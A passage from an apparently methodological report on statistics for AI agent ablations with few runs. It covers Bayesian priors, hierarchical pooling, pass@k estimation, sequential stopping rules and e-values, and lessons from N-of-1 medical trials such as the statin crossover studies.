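The choice of prior can matter far more when both arms nearly always fail or nearly always succeed. Dablander and colleagues reanalysed 39 null results from a medical journal and found a median Bayes factor in favour of no difference of 12.3 with flat priors and 4.8 with the log-odds prior. In a calculated example where all 100 results in each arm were failures, flat priors favoured no difference by 51 to 1 and the log-odds prior by only 1.4 to 1. Agents often fail every run of a hard task, with or without the component under test, and flat priors would make those failures look like strong evidence that the component does nothing. The log-odds prior therefore seems the better default for ablations.

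### Building a prior from earlier ablations

A developer who has tested components before can base the prior on those results instead of using a default. Suppose the developer later ran twenty earlier changes to the harness many more times, and four proved to help. That record supports prior odds of 1 to 4 for the next change, the same odds given to the reader above. Applying the beta update to the same record, with a flat prior on the share of changes that work, gives a posterior mean of 5/22, or 23%.

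The developer can also use the earlier tests to estimate a realistic effect size. If the four useful changes typically raised the success rate from about 40% to 60%, the developer can compare that hypothesis with one in which both versions have a 50% success rate. The Bayes factor is then 1.9, which raises a prior of 20% to 32%.

The record has to include failures. A list of only published ablations, or only changes the team kept because they looked good in a few runs, will overstate how often changes work and how much they add.

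Earlier runs of a related agent can also supply a prior for the success rates of the agent being tested. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) simulated eight models answering 30 questions, altered each model slightly to imitate an update, and counted the old versions' results as if they were runs of the new ones. The update changed the models' ranking in about 86% of simulations. With few new trials, the old results still made the estimated ranking more accurate. But when the prior contained 16 old trials per question, it began to hurt accuracy as new trials accumulated. Hariri and colleagues don't yet have a general rule for how much weight to give old results. One cautious option is to count several old runs as a single new one.

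### When the prior dominates

Critics object that with four runs per arm, the posterior depends mostly on the prior. The developer can check how much it does by repeating the calculation with different priors.

| Prior | With tool | Without tool | P(tool helps) before | P(tool helps) after | Expected gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | Beta(5, 5) | Beta(5, 5) | 0.50 | 0.78 | 14 points |
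| Flat | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 33 points |
| Optimistic | Beta(2, 1) | Beta(1, 2) | 0.83 | 0.96 | 43 points |

The sceptical prior is equivalent to having already seen five successes and five failures in each arm. Under all three priors the tool is probably better, but the estimates of how much it adds differ by a factor of three. A stronger sceptical prior, equivalent to 25 successes and 25 failures per arm, would give a probability of only 0.65 that the tool is better. The developer can therefore report that the runs favour the tool, but not that it adds 33 points. The decision to ship it depends on costs as well as on the posterior.

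So the objection is largely correct about the size of the effect. Luettgau and colleagues reply that a Bayesian at least states the prior, so others can criticise it and substitute their own. They add that a flat prior is often indefensible, because evaluators usually know something about how hard a task is. Bowyer and colleagues are warier of informative priors, which can narrow the intervals but are optimal only when based on reliable prior knowledge. Evaluators seldom have that knowledge, so they keep to flat priors in their own work. When they simulated models that were much better or much worse than a flat prior implies, the Bayesian intervals generally still covered the truth at least as often as the textbook ones.

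A prior also reduces the effect of luck on the estimate. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026), which describes a system that updates beliefs about an agent's skills from its verified runs, explains that the posterior mean is biased towards the prior but varies less from one experiment to the next. With four runs and a flat prior, the posterior mean has a root-mean-square error of about 17 percentage points whatever the true success rate is. The raw success rate has an error of 25 points if the true rate is 50%, but only 11 points if it is 95%. The posterior mean is more accurate for true rates between roughly 13% and 87%.

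A flat prior describes success rates poorly for many agent tasks. Luettgau and colleagues ran four models ten times on each of the 165 tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and found that on most tasks the models either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. For such tasks, the results on other tasks can supply a better prior.

### Partial pooling

When an experimenter has four runs on each of many tasks, a hierarchical model can combine information across tasks through partial pooling. This is a compromise between analysing each task separately, which leaves each estimate dependent on only four runs, and pooling all the runs together, which hides the differences between easy and hard tasks.

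A hierarchical Bayesian model treats each task's success rate as a draw from one distribution shared by all the tasks. It estimates the centre and spread of that distribution from all the results at once. The shared distribution then acts as the prior for each task's success rate, and the task's own runs update that prior.

HiBayES, the software framework that Luettgau and colleagues built at AISI, does this for GAIA with a beta-binomial model. It gives each task a beta distribution with a = pφ and b = (1−p)φ, where p is the success rate predicted from the language model, its reasoning effort, the task's difficulty level and the task itself, and φ acts as the number of imaginary runs. When φ is large, success rates stay close to p, and when it is small, most lie near 0 or 1. The table shows two invented cases in which the agent succeeds in half its runs overall.

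| Result on one task | Raw rate | Estimate if φ = 4 | Estimate if φ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 100% | 75% | 95% |
| 3 of 4 | 75% | 63% | 73% |
| 1 of 4 | 25% | 38% | 27% |
| 0 of 4 | 0% | 25% | 5% |

If success rates across tasks are mostly middling, four successes in four runs probably included some luck, and the model lowers the estimate substantially. If most tasks are all-or-nothing, the model lowers it only slightly. The model has to allow for run-to-run noise when estimating φ. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that tasks with identical true success rates can show different observed rates after a few attempts.

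For an ablation, the model would also give each task its own tool effect and draw those effects from a shared distribution. Suppose the developer repeats the experiment on five tasks and gets 3 against 1 on every one. If the tool has the same effect on all of them, the Bayes factors multiply. The factor of 1.9 for a rise from 40% to 60% becomes 1.9 to the fifth power, about 25, and the reader who began at 20% ends at 86%. A hierarchical model supports a more cautious conclusion, because it allows the effect to differ between tasks.

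Pooling can also replace the corrections for testing several arms. If a developer tests five useless tools with separate flat priors and eight runs each, on a task the agent solves half the time, the chance that at least one reaches a 0.90 posterior probability of helping is about 54%. A hierarchical model that draws the tools' effects from one distribution pulls a lucky tool's estimate towards the others, so Luettgau and colleagues consider further adjustment unnecessary. But switching from p-values to posteriors does not correct for testing several tools if each tool keeps its own flat prior.

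### HiBayES on real evaluations

Luettgau and colleagues first applied HiBayES to one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The model correctly answered about 47% of the coding questions and 84% of the reasoning questions. Averaging over all the questions gives about 78%, because most of them are reasoning questions, whereas HiBayES gave an overall estimate midway between the two domains. They also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o, using hundreds or thousands of answers per benchmark. HiBayES and ordinary t-tests gave similar differences, as one would expect with so much data.

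The GAIA analysis is closer to the developer's situation. A beta-binomial model predicted the results better than an ordinary binomial one, which assumes less variation in success rates between tasks. More reasoning effort helped the model o3-mini at every difficulty level and o1 on all but the hard tasks. These estimated effects are better evidence that reasoning effort matters than the better fit, which Luettgau and colleagues also cite, because the better-fitting model differs from their null model in both the effort term and the beta-binomial form. Although they call this a low-data setting, it had ten runs per task and 11,650 in all, so the analysis is little guide to an experiment with eight runs.

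*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compared four methods: simple confidence intervals, which treat every result as independent; an item-level bootstrap, which resamples individual items; a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of related results; and a hierarchical Bayesian model. On question-and-answer benchmarks, the methods that ignored the grouping gave biased estimates that could make models appear to differ when they didn't. The hierarchical model was less biased.

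The comparison then reduced the amount of data on an agentic benchmark, which shifted the cluster bootstrap's estimates substantially. The hierarchical model's estimates were the most stable of the four, and its estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's. Stability is an advantage when only a few runs are possible, but stable estimates can still be inaccurate, because a strong prior keeps them stable even when the prior is wrong.

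Bowyer and colleagues tested the accuracy of intervals on simulated benchmarks with clustered questions. Only the Bayesian model that allowed for the clusters produced intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. It had an advantage because the data were simulated from the same kind of model.

In HiBayES, Luettgau and colleagues also treat two models' performance as the same if one model's credible interval lies entirely inside the other's, which is risky with few runs. With flat priors, 2 successes in 4 runs gives an interval from 15% to 85%, and 20 successes in 40 runs gives one from 35% to 65%. The second interval lies inside the first, but the first model could still be far better or worse than the second.

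### Does pooling assume that the tasks are alike?

Partial pooling assumes that, before seeing the results, the experimenter has no reason to expect one task in the group to differ from another in a particular direction. If one task needs long planning and four are quick lookups, an average over all five could hide a large benefit on the planning task. In that case, the experimenter can add the known difference to the model, as HiBayES does with GAIA's difficulty levels, or analyze the tasks separately.

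The data can also help decide whether to pool results across tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial that compared people using language models with people using only the internet, fitted two statistical models to results from five tasks. One estimated each task's effect independently, and the other partially pooled the effects. The researchers chose the pooled model because it did better in cross-validation, which tests how well a model predicts results left out of the fitting.

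With very few tasks, however, the data provide little information about how much the tasks differ, so the prior on the spread determines how strongly the model pools. For its comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, HiBayES used a prior under which models typically differ by about 0.1 in log odds, or 2.5 percentage points near a 50% success rate. Thousands of answers can outweigh this prior, but a developer who used it with only eight runs would find hardly any difference between arms, whatever the results.

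Prior information can sometimes help detect a real effect. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example with three tasks, one of which has only a few questions. Two models differ, but the bootstrap interval for the difference runs from −0.059 to 0.0097, which includes zero. The paper recommends a hierarchical model instead, because prior information about the tasks reduces the noise from the small task. The improvement therefore depends on the quality of that information.

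### Estimating pass@k from few runs

Some developers care less about a single attempt than about pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The standard estimate from n runs with s successes is 1 − C(n−s, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. This is the share of groups of k runs that contain at least one success. For the agent with the planning tool, this estimate of pass@2 is 100%, because only one run failed, so every pair of runs includes a success. The flat-prior posterior gives 86%.

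The formula stops working when k is larger than the number of runs. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that any unbiased estimate of pass@k needs at least k runs. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that with fewer runs, an evaluator has to extrapolate using a model of how success rates vary.

A beta posterior gives a pass@k estimate for any k, but the estimate may depend mostly on the prior. After four failures in four runs, a flat prior leads to Beta(1, 5) and predicts a 67% chance of at least one success in the next ten attempts. Few people would accept that prediction after watching an agent fail four times. In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues instead estimate the prior from the other tasks in the benchmark. In their tests on three coding benchmarks, modeling a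 separate group of tasks with no chance of success was particularly useful where many tasks had success rates at or near zero.

Hariri and colleagues prefer not to rank models by pass@k because it varies so much when trials are few. They instead use the posterior mean of the success rate, with an interval, and extend the beta update to outcomes with several grades, such as failed, partly correct and correct. In tests with eleven models on two mathematics contests, their ranking settled after an average of 44 trials per question on one contest and 27 on the other, compared with about 70 and 49 for the best pass@k variant. On a third contest, AIME 2025, their ranking hadn't settled after 80 trials.

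That is a stronger argument against pass@k than for Bayesian updating. Hariri and colleagues prove that with a flat prior their method ranks models exactly as the plain average does, so all it adds is a measure of uncertainty. For two simulated models with true success rates of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions, 80 trials per question ranked them correctly only 84% of the time. Reaching 95% took about 199 trials per question.

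## Sequential designs that add runs until the evidence suffices

After 3 successes in 4 runs with the planning tool and 1 in 4 without it, most developers would run the agent a few more times before declaring a result or giving up. Advocates of sequential designs think they are right to do so, because a fixed number of runs wastes money when the answer is obvious early and leaves the question unresolved when more runs are needed. The advocates ask only that developers choose a stopping rule in advance and use a test that allows for repeated looks at the results.

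### What repeated looks do to false alarms

If the tool does nothing, a developer who tests after each new result and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 is more likely to get a false positive than one who tests only once at that threshold, because each extra test is another chance for a false positive. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated this effect in 1969, and *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003) reprints some of their figures for matched pairs tested one after another.

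| Maximum number of pairs | False alarms, win or loss per pair | False alarms, continuous score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | 19.4% |
| 20 | 10.7% | 24.8% |
| 50 | 17.1% | 32.0% |
| 100 | 22.7% | 37.4% |

The middle column rises slowly because wins and losses are a coarse measure. Even five straight wins give a two-sided p-value of 0.0625, so none of the first five looks can produce a false alarm.

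Fisher's test on two arms is coarser still. If the developer alternates the arms and applies the two-sided test after every pair of runs, no result can reach significance before the fourth pair. When the agent solves the task half the time with or without the tool, which is close to the worst case, the chance of a false alarm is 0.8% by the fourth pair, 2.3% by the fifth and 4.6% by the tenth, and it passes 5% at the eleventh. A developer who will never go beyond ten runs per arm can therefore test after every pair and still keep false alarms below 5%. If the tool raises the success rate from 25% to 75%, this procedure detects the improvement 54% of the time, compared with 42% for one test at the end, and it uses about eight pairs on average instead of ten.

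This allowance applies only to pass/fail counts and Fisher's test. With partial-progress scores and no ties, a permutation test at five runs per arm rejects in 12 of 252 arrangements, or 4.8%. An extra look at four runs per arm raises the total false-positive rate above 5%.

For longer experiments, the standard way to limit false alarms is to use a stricter threshold at each look. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated that testing at 0.05 on each of five looks produces a false alarm 14% of the time, and that a threshold of 0.0158 lowers this to 5%. For two looks the threshold is 0.0294. A developer could plan looks at four and eight runs per arm, since a clean sweep at four has a p-value of 0.0286, just under the threshold.

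The stricter threshold can leave a trial without a firm conclusion. In Pocock's own example, a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, the fifth and last analysis gave a p-value below 0.05 but above 0.0158, so he called the difference interesting but inconclusive. Extra analyses also raise the number of patients a trial may need. In an example in the textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a trial with 90% power needs 168 patients with one analysis and up to 220 with ten, though it will often stop well before 220.

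Stopping early also exaggerates the effect. The same chapter simulates trials with a true effect of 0.35 and finds an average estimate of 0.53 among those that reach significance. The distortion can be extreme in agent experiments. An experiment that stops on Fisher's test after four pairs always has observed rates of 100% and 0%, whatever the true rates are.

### Wald's test

During the Second World War, Abraham Wald developed a quality-control test designed for checking the results after every observation. His sequential probability ratio test compares two specific hypotheses. For the planning tool, H0 could be that the agent succeeds half the time in both arms, and H1 that it succeeds 75% of the time with the tool and 25% without it. After each result, the developer updates the likelihood ratio R, which is the probability of all the results so far under H1 divided by their probability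 under H0. Testing continues while R stays between a lower threshold B and an upper threshold A.

The thresholds follow from the error rates the developer will accept. Let α be the chance of choosing H1 when H0 is true, and β the chance of choosing H0 when H1 is true. Every sequence of runs that ends at or above A is at least A times as probable under H1 as under H0. Adding up all such sequences gives 1 − β ≥ Aα. The sequences that end at or below B give β ≤ B(1 − α) in the same way. Wald treated both as equalities, so

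A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α).

For α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, the thresholds are 16 and about 0.21. The error rates are approximate because R usually overshoots the threshold, but the false-alarm rate can't exceed 1/A, which is 6.25% here.

A success with the tool or a failure without it multiplies R by 0.75/0.5, or 1.5. A failure with the tool or a success without it multiplies R by 0.5. The first four pairs in the table reproduce the developer's result of 3 against 1, and the rest are invented.

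| Pair | With tool | R | Without tool | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 1.50 | failure | 2.25 |
| 2 | success | 3.38 | success | 1.69 |
| 3 | failure | 0.84 | failure | 1.27 |
| 4 | success | 1.90 | failure | 2.85 |
| 5 | success | 4.27 | failure | 6.41 |
| 6 | success | 9.61 | failure | 14.42 |
| 7 | success | 21.62 | failure | 32.44 |

After eight runs R is only 2.85, so the developer continues. The seventh pair raises R above 16, so the developer stops and chooses H1.

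Applying the thresholds only after complete pairs is safer. If both arms share a success rate p, the average multiplier for a pair is (0.5 + p)(1.5 − p), which never exceeds 1. The 6.25% limit then holds for any shared success rate, not only 50%.

This test needs an average of about seven pairs if H1 is true and five if H0 is true, according to Wald's formulas, which give slightly low figures because they ignore the overshoot. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about twelve pairs. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates has a shorter average length when both hypotheses are this specific (recounted in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025).

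Wald's test can be slow when the true effect lies between the two hypotheses. If the tool raises the success rate from 45% to 55%, for example, R may take many runs to reach either threshold. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that this is one reason clinical researchers rarely adopted the test. A developer with a budget has to cap the number of runs and accept that some experiments will end without a decision.

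### Betting on which arm wins

Wald's test requires a guess at how much the tool helps. E-values require less commitment to one guess. They measure evidence as the winnings from a series of fair bets against the hypothesis of no difference, and the bettor can change the stake before each bet.

For two arms, the simplest bet is on discordant pairs, in which one arm succeeds and the other fails. If the tool does nothing, each arm is equally likely to be the one that succeeds. The developer starts with one dollar and, before each pair, bets part of the current balance on the tool at even odds. If both runs succeed or both fail, the developer gets the stake back. The e-value is the developer's current balance in dollars.

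No betting strategy makes money on average in a fair game. Jean Ville also proved that someone who starts such a game with one dollar has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, however long they play and whenever they choose to stop. Reaching 20 dollars therefore justifies a claim at a 5% error rate. The developer can pause, stop when the budget runs out, or add runs next month because the result looked promising, and the error rate still won't exceed 5%.

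No experiment can reach $20 with fewer than five discordant pairs. The money grows fastest when the developer stakes all of it on every pair, which doubles it with each win, so the starting dollar becomes $16 after four straight wins and $32 after five. A developer who would also report that the tool does harm has to split the starting dollar between two opposite bets, and then needs at least six pairs.

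Staking everything is reckless because a single loss reduces wealth to zero for good. The best stake depends on how often the tool wins. With success rates of 75% and 25%, the tool wins 90% of discordant pairs, and wealth grows fastest with a stake of 80%. Each win then multiplies wealth by 1.8 and each loss by 0.2. These are the likelihood ratios 0.9/0.5 and 0.1/0.5, so the developer is running Wald's test on the discordant pairs. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) notes this equivalence for any two specific hypotheses. The smaller stake does slow growth during a winning streak, since five straight wins multiply wealth by only 18.9, compared with 32 when staking everything.

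The developer's eight runs can yield two wins and two ties or three wins and one loss, depending on how they are paired. An 80% stake gives 3.2 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. The developer should therefore pair runs by their order and fix that rule before starting.

*Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) explains that e-values from independent experiments, unlike p-values, can be combined by multiplying them. If one team's runs give an e-value of 4 and another team's fresh runs give 5, the combined e-value is 20. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to audits in which a tester picks each case after seeing the previous result. They note that such audits often have only 10 to 50 cases. Their method sometimes reached a conclusion with as few as 20, which is a small number for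 an audit but a large one for many agent experiments.

### Tests built for 10 to 60 trials

Robotics researchers, like people who test agents, often have only a few runs to learn from. Someone has to reset the test scene after each attempt, so a comparison of two robot policies (the programs that turn camera images into movements) usually gets 10 to 60 trials. Snyder and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute and Princeton designed a test called STEP for this range.

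An e-value remains valid for an unlimited number of trials, which reduces power if the experiment will end at fifty anyway. With STEP, the researcher sets a maximum number of trials in advance, and the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm is divided evenly over them. For each number of trials up to the maximum, a computer calculates the exact probability of every pair of success counts. It marks as many pairs as possible as stopping points while keeping the chance of a false alarm so far within the share allotted up to that trial, whatever success rate the two systems have in common. The researcher therefore knows every stopping point before the first trial.

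| Comparison | Observed success rates | Maximum trials per policy | Trials until STEP decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, early and later versions of one policy | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, two policies | 68% and 76% | 100 | no decision |

Detecting a gap of 52 points took only eight trials per policy, which an agent developer could run. For gaps like the one in the carrot task, Snyder and colleagues estimate that a confident answer would take at most about 500 trials per policy.

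Snyder and colleagues also report that STEP needs up to 32% fewer trials than rival sequential methods. That figure combines three simulated tasks, on which STEP used a total of 392 trials per policy and the slowest rival used 578. The whole saving came from one task, where the two policies succeeded 0% and 3% of the time. On each of the other two tasks, one of the rivals finished slightly sooner than STEP. STEP therefore helps most when successes are rare, and it would probably save few trials for a developer comparing agents with middling success rates. They also ran Barnard's test repeatedly as the trials came in, which produced too many false positives.

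STEP accepts only success or failure as a trial's result. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, N-SCORE, which accepts any score between 0 and 1. N-SCORE is a betting method that multiplies its wealth by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀) after each trial, where r₁ is the new policy's score and r₀ is the old one's. The stake ξ is between 0 and 1 and depends only on earlier trials.

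On five physical tasks with up to 50 trials per policy, N-SCORE with partial scores used a total of 286 trials. STEP with pass/fail results used 376, and running every trial would have taken 500. On an apple-cutting task, partial scores allowed a decision after 29 trials per policy, while no pass/fail method allowed one within 50. The savings were larger in simulation, where N-SCORE used 598 trials and STEP used 1,280.

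Partial scores don't remove the five-pair minimum, because a pair can at most double the wealth, and only when one run scores 1 and the other 0. The developer's invented checkpoint scores in the section on exact tests differed by 0.35 on average. If every pair differed by that amount, the wealth would take ten pairs at full stake to reach 20.

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) extends N-SCORE to more than two policies by adding a correction for multiple comparisons. The method gives each pair of policies a share of the total error allowance. When one comparison reaches a decision, its share passes to the others, and the method prioritizes new trials for policies whose comparisons are still undecided. It needed up to 50% fewer physical trials than a Bonferroni correction.

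AnyRank can also stop with a partial ranking. After 5,106 trials of seven policies from a public robot leaderboard, it placed two policies at the bottom and left the other five unranked, at an error rate of 10%. The leaderboard's usual method ranked all seven, but it had ordered some of them differently with fewer trials.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise

Sometimes an evaluator only wants to know how often an agent succeeds, without comparing two arms. AISI's optstop, a software library that Pilditch describes, keeps running tasks until the credible interval for that rate is narrow enough. By default it uses a 97% interval and stops when the width falls below 0.05, or 2.5 percentage points on either side of the midpoint.

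The library applies this rule to single tasks and to groups of tasks, where a hierarchical model combines the results. A fallback rule stops the test when the interval has almost stopped shrinking. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before checking it, so that a string of early failures doesn't end the test before a rare success can occur.

Pilditch tested the method on nine evaluations, each with about 200 items and 10 repetitions per item. It would have removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials, and the resulting scores differed from those based on all the trials by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reduction was 59% to 84% for pass/fail results and 93% to 97% for continuous scores, which carry more information per trial.

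Those savings came from a plan of some 2,000 trials, and a developer with ten runs of one task can't expect them. For a single task, optstop uses a beta posterior with a weak prior that depends partly on the data. Its 97% interval is about 25 percentage points wide after ten successes in ten runs, and 60 points wide after five successes in ten. The default limit is 5 points. Getting below it would take 58 straight successes, or nearly 1,900 runs of an agent that succeeds half the time. With ten pass/fail runs of a single task, only the fallback rule could stop the test, and a fallback stop doesn't mean the estimate is precise.

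A narrow interval may also miss the true value. In Pilditch's simulations, the group model's 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. He attributes the shortfall to limited data and stresses that optstop guarantees an interval's width but not its coverage.

### May a Bayesian ignore the stopping rule?

Pilditch uses the stopping rule principle to justify stopping whenever the interval looks good. Under this principle, the reason for stopping doesn't affect what can be inferred from the data. Suppose an agent succeeds three times and then fails. If its success rate is θ, the probability of those results is θ³(1 − θ), whether the developer planned four runs or planned to stop at the first failure. A flat prior therefore gives a Beta(4, 2) posterior in both cases.

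The p-value depends on the developer's plan for when to stop. For the hypothesis that the agent succeeds half the time, the one-sided p-value is 5/16, or 0.31, if the developer planned four runs, and 1/8, or 0.125, if the developer planned to stop at the first failure. Bayesians find it absurd that the same four transcripts should support different conclusions because of what the developer intended.

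Their critics point to error rates. Suppose a developer with flat priors checks the results after every pair of runs and announces that the tool helps once the posterior probability that it does reaches 0.95. Two successes with the tool and two failures without it are enough to reach that threshold. If the tool does nothing and the agent solves the task half the time, the developer has a 6% chance of wrongly announcing an improvement within two pairs and a 14% chance within ten. A reader can't tell from the posterior that the developer kept checking until it reached the threshold.

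A Bayesian can reply that this calculation assumes a useless tool, which has zero probability under flat priors. If tools varied as the prior assumes, at least 95% of the announcements would be correct, however the developer chose when to stop. The mathematics is sound, but the guarantee holds only if the prior is realistic. Flat priors give too much weight to effects much larger than most harness changes have, so a developer who uses them and stops when the results look good will make many false announcements. A prior based on earlier ablations, with a substantial probability of no effect, would prevent most of them.

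Bayesians and frequentists can use the same number when the hypothesis of no difference has no unknown quantities, such as even odds on each discordant pair. The Bayes factor against that hypothesis is then also an e-value, so a Bayesian who waits for a Bayes factor of 20 will raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time. The principle also requires a prior fixed before the data are seen, and Pilditch acknowledges that optstop's prior for single tasks isn't fixed in advance. Reporting the stopping rule takes one sentence and lets both Bayesian and frequentist readers judge the result.

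### What a small cap costs

Sequential tests save runs when the maximum number of runs is high and the difference is large. When the maximum is only a few runs, they save few, and correcting for repeated looks at the data reduces power. The table gives the chance of detecting an improvement from 25% to 75%, using one-sided tests with a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

| Method | At most 5 runs per arm | At most 10 runs per arm |
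|---|---|---|
| Fisher's test once, at the end | 24% | 62% |
| Betting everything on each pair | 6% | 52% |
| Betting 80% on each pair | 0% | 39% |

With five runs per arm, the all-in bettor has to win every pair to reach 20, and the cautious bettor can't reach it at all. With ten runs per arm, the all-in bettor has ten percentage points less power but uses only 6.4 pairs on average. That may be a good trade if each run costs $90, but it relies on an unusually large effect. With a smaller effect, an early loss is much more likely.

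Sequential runs also take longer than parallel ones. If a run lasts 12 hours, seven pairs run one after another take three and a half days, while a developer with enough hardware could finish all fourteen runs overnight. Running a few pairs at a time and checking the results after each batch is a reasonable compromise. Every method here assumes that the agent and its task stay the same throughout, so a long sequence should keep alternating between the arms.

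For a developer who can do at most ten runs per arm and has pass/fail results, the best of these options is probably the simplest one, Fisher's two-sided test after every pair of runs, with the cap fixed in advance. At four runs per arm, no sequential method helps, because an e-value can't reach 20, and both Fisher's test and Wald's test from the worked example can declare an improvement only if one arm passes all four runs and the other fails all four.

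## Repeated crossover within one task and the lessons of N-of-1 trials

In an N-of-1 trial, a doctor gives one patient a drug, withdraws it and gives it again several times, then compares the periods on the drug with the periods off it. A developer who cares about one task, such as a data migration that the agent will repeat every month, can test the planning tool in the same way. Both arms use the same task, so neither can look better because it got easier work. Switching back and forth also shows whether an apparent improvement returns each time the tool is restored.

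### Pairs of periods in random order

The name "N-of-1 trial" dates from *Determining Optimal Therapy* (Guyatt, Sackett and colleagues, 1986). A single patient goes through pairs of treatment periods, taking the active drug in one period of each pair and a matching placebo in the other, in random order. Neither the patient nor the doctor knows which is which, according to the same group's *A clinician's guide for conducting randomized trials in individual patients*. Many trials add a washout, a gap without treatment that lets one drug wear off before the next period. If the washout is too short, the earlier drug still affects the patient in the later period, which is called carryover.

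The first patient had badly controlled asthma and took several drugs, including theophylline. *The history and development of N of 1 trials* (Mirza, Punja and colleagues, 2017) recounts that he ended the trial after two pairs of treatment periods because the answer seemed obvious to him. When the doctors unblinded the results, his symptoms turned out to have been much worse on theophylline. He stopped taking it and stayed better on a lower dose of steroids.

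With two pairs, a significance test that counts only which period of each pair went better can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.5. But the doctor also had a daily symptom diary, and the improvement lasted after the drug was stopped. The doctor only had to decide whether one man should keep taking a drug that seemed to harm him.

Guyatt's group at McMaster University completed 57 N-of-1 trials within two years. Mirza and colleagues, who include Guyatt, report that 88% had a definite result and that 39% of the doctors changed their treatment plan. Interest then faded. Trials comparing the N-of-1 approach with usual care generally found no dramatic benefit, and pharmacists had to prepare matching placebos while doctors had to write questionnaires and instruct patients. Most of that work is unnecessary with agents, because a script can shuffle the runs and reset the machine between them.

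Researchers have often reported these trials badly. In *CONSORT extension for reporting N-of-1 trials (CENT) 2015*, Shamseer, Sampson and colleagues (2015) cite a review of 100 published reports. In 79% of the reports, researchers named no primary outcome. In 91% they didn't say whether they had checked for carryover, and in 97% they didn't say whether they had checked for period effects, which are changes that time alone would have produced. Under the CENT standard, researchers should publish the full planned sequence of periods, the actual sequence and the reasons for any difference. Agent developers could do the same, listing crashed and repeated runs among the differences. For trials with fewer than three crossovers, Shamseer and colleagues doubt that a valid sample-size calculation is possible and recommend reporting the posterior probability or odds that one treatment is better.

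### What repetition revealed about statins

Many people stop taking statins, which lower cholesterol, because of muscle pain and other symptoms. But placebo-controlled trials with more than 80,000 participants had found no more symptoms on statins than on placebo. Two British teams used N-of-1 trials to investigate.

The SAMSON trial, first reported in 2020, recruited 60 people who had given up statins because of side effects. *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial of Statin, Placebo, and No Treatment* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) gives the full results. Each participant received twelve one-month bottles in random order, four with a statin, four with a placebo and four empty, and scored their symptoms every day from 0 to 100. The average score was 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 on placebo and 16.3 on the statin. The placebo therefore produced about 90% of the extra symptoms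 that the statin did. Doctors use the term "nocebo effect" for harm caused by expecting harm.

StatinWISE was larger but had no tablet-free periods. In *Statin treatment and muscle symptoms*, Herrett, Williamson and colleagues (2021) assigned 200 patients to six two-month periods, three on a statin and three on placebo. The 151 patients who reported scores for both statin and placebo periods rated their muscle symptoms on average 0.11 points lower on the statin, on a scale from 0 to 10, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 lower to 0.14 higher.

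Before the SAMSON trial, its participants had started a statin, felt ill and stopped. The trial confirmed that starting tablets brought on symptoms and that stopping relieved them, often within three days, but the same thing happened with the placebo. A single switch from statin to nothing could not have revealed this. One month on the statin was not always typical either, as one participant had extreme symptoms immediately in the second and third statin months but not in the first.

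Howard and colleagues explain why informal switching misleads people even without a nocebo effect. Patients stop their tablets when they feel worst, then tend to improve anyway, and restart when they feel well and can only get worse. Developers can make the same mistake. Suppose an agent solves a task half the time with or without the planning tool, and the developer adds the tool only after a failure. Half of the next runs will succeed and make the tool look helpful, but none can make it look harmful, because each follows a failure. Deciding in advance which runs will use the tool prevents this.

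The equivalent of a placebo would be a sham tool that makes the agent write as much as the planning tool does, but only to restate its instructions. If the agent did equally well with both tools, and better than with neither, the benefit would come from the extra writing rather than the plan. Blinding also matters when people or models grade the runs, because a visible plan reveals which arm produced the work.

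SAMSON also shows how little can sometimes be learned about one individual. The team had planned to calculate a nocebo ratio for each participant, dividing the extra symptoms on placebo by the extra symptoms on the statin. For some people the divisor was close to zero or negative, and the average ratio was 2.2 with a confidence interval from −62.3 to 66.7. On a statistician's advice, the team pooled the scores before dividing. Percentage gains on single tasks are unstable in the same way when the baseline score is near zero.

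### Telling individual effects from noise

Among the 113 StatinWISE patients who received their own results, 17 had averaged at least one point worse on the statin. With only three periods of each treatment, some of them may have scored worse because a bad month happened to fall in a statin period, not because they react badly to statins.

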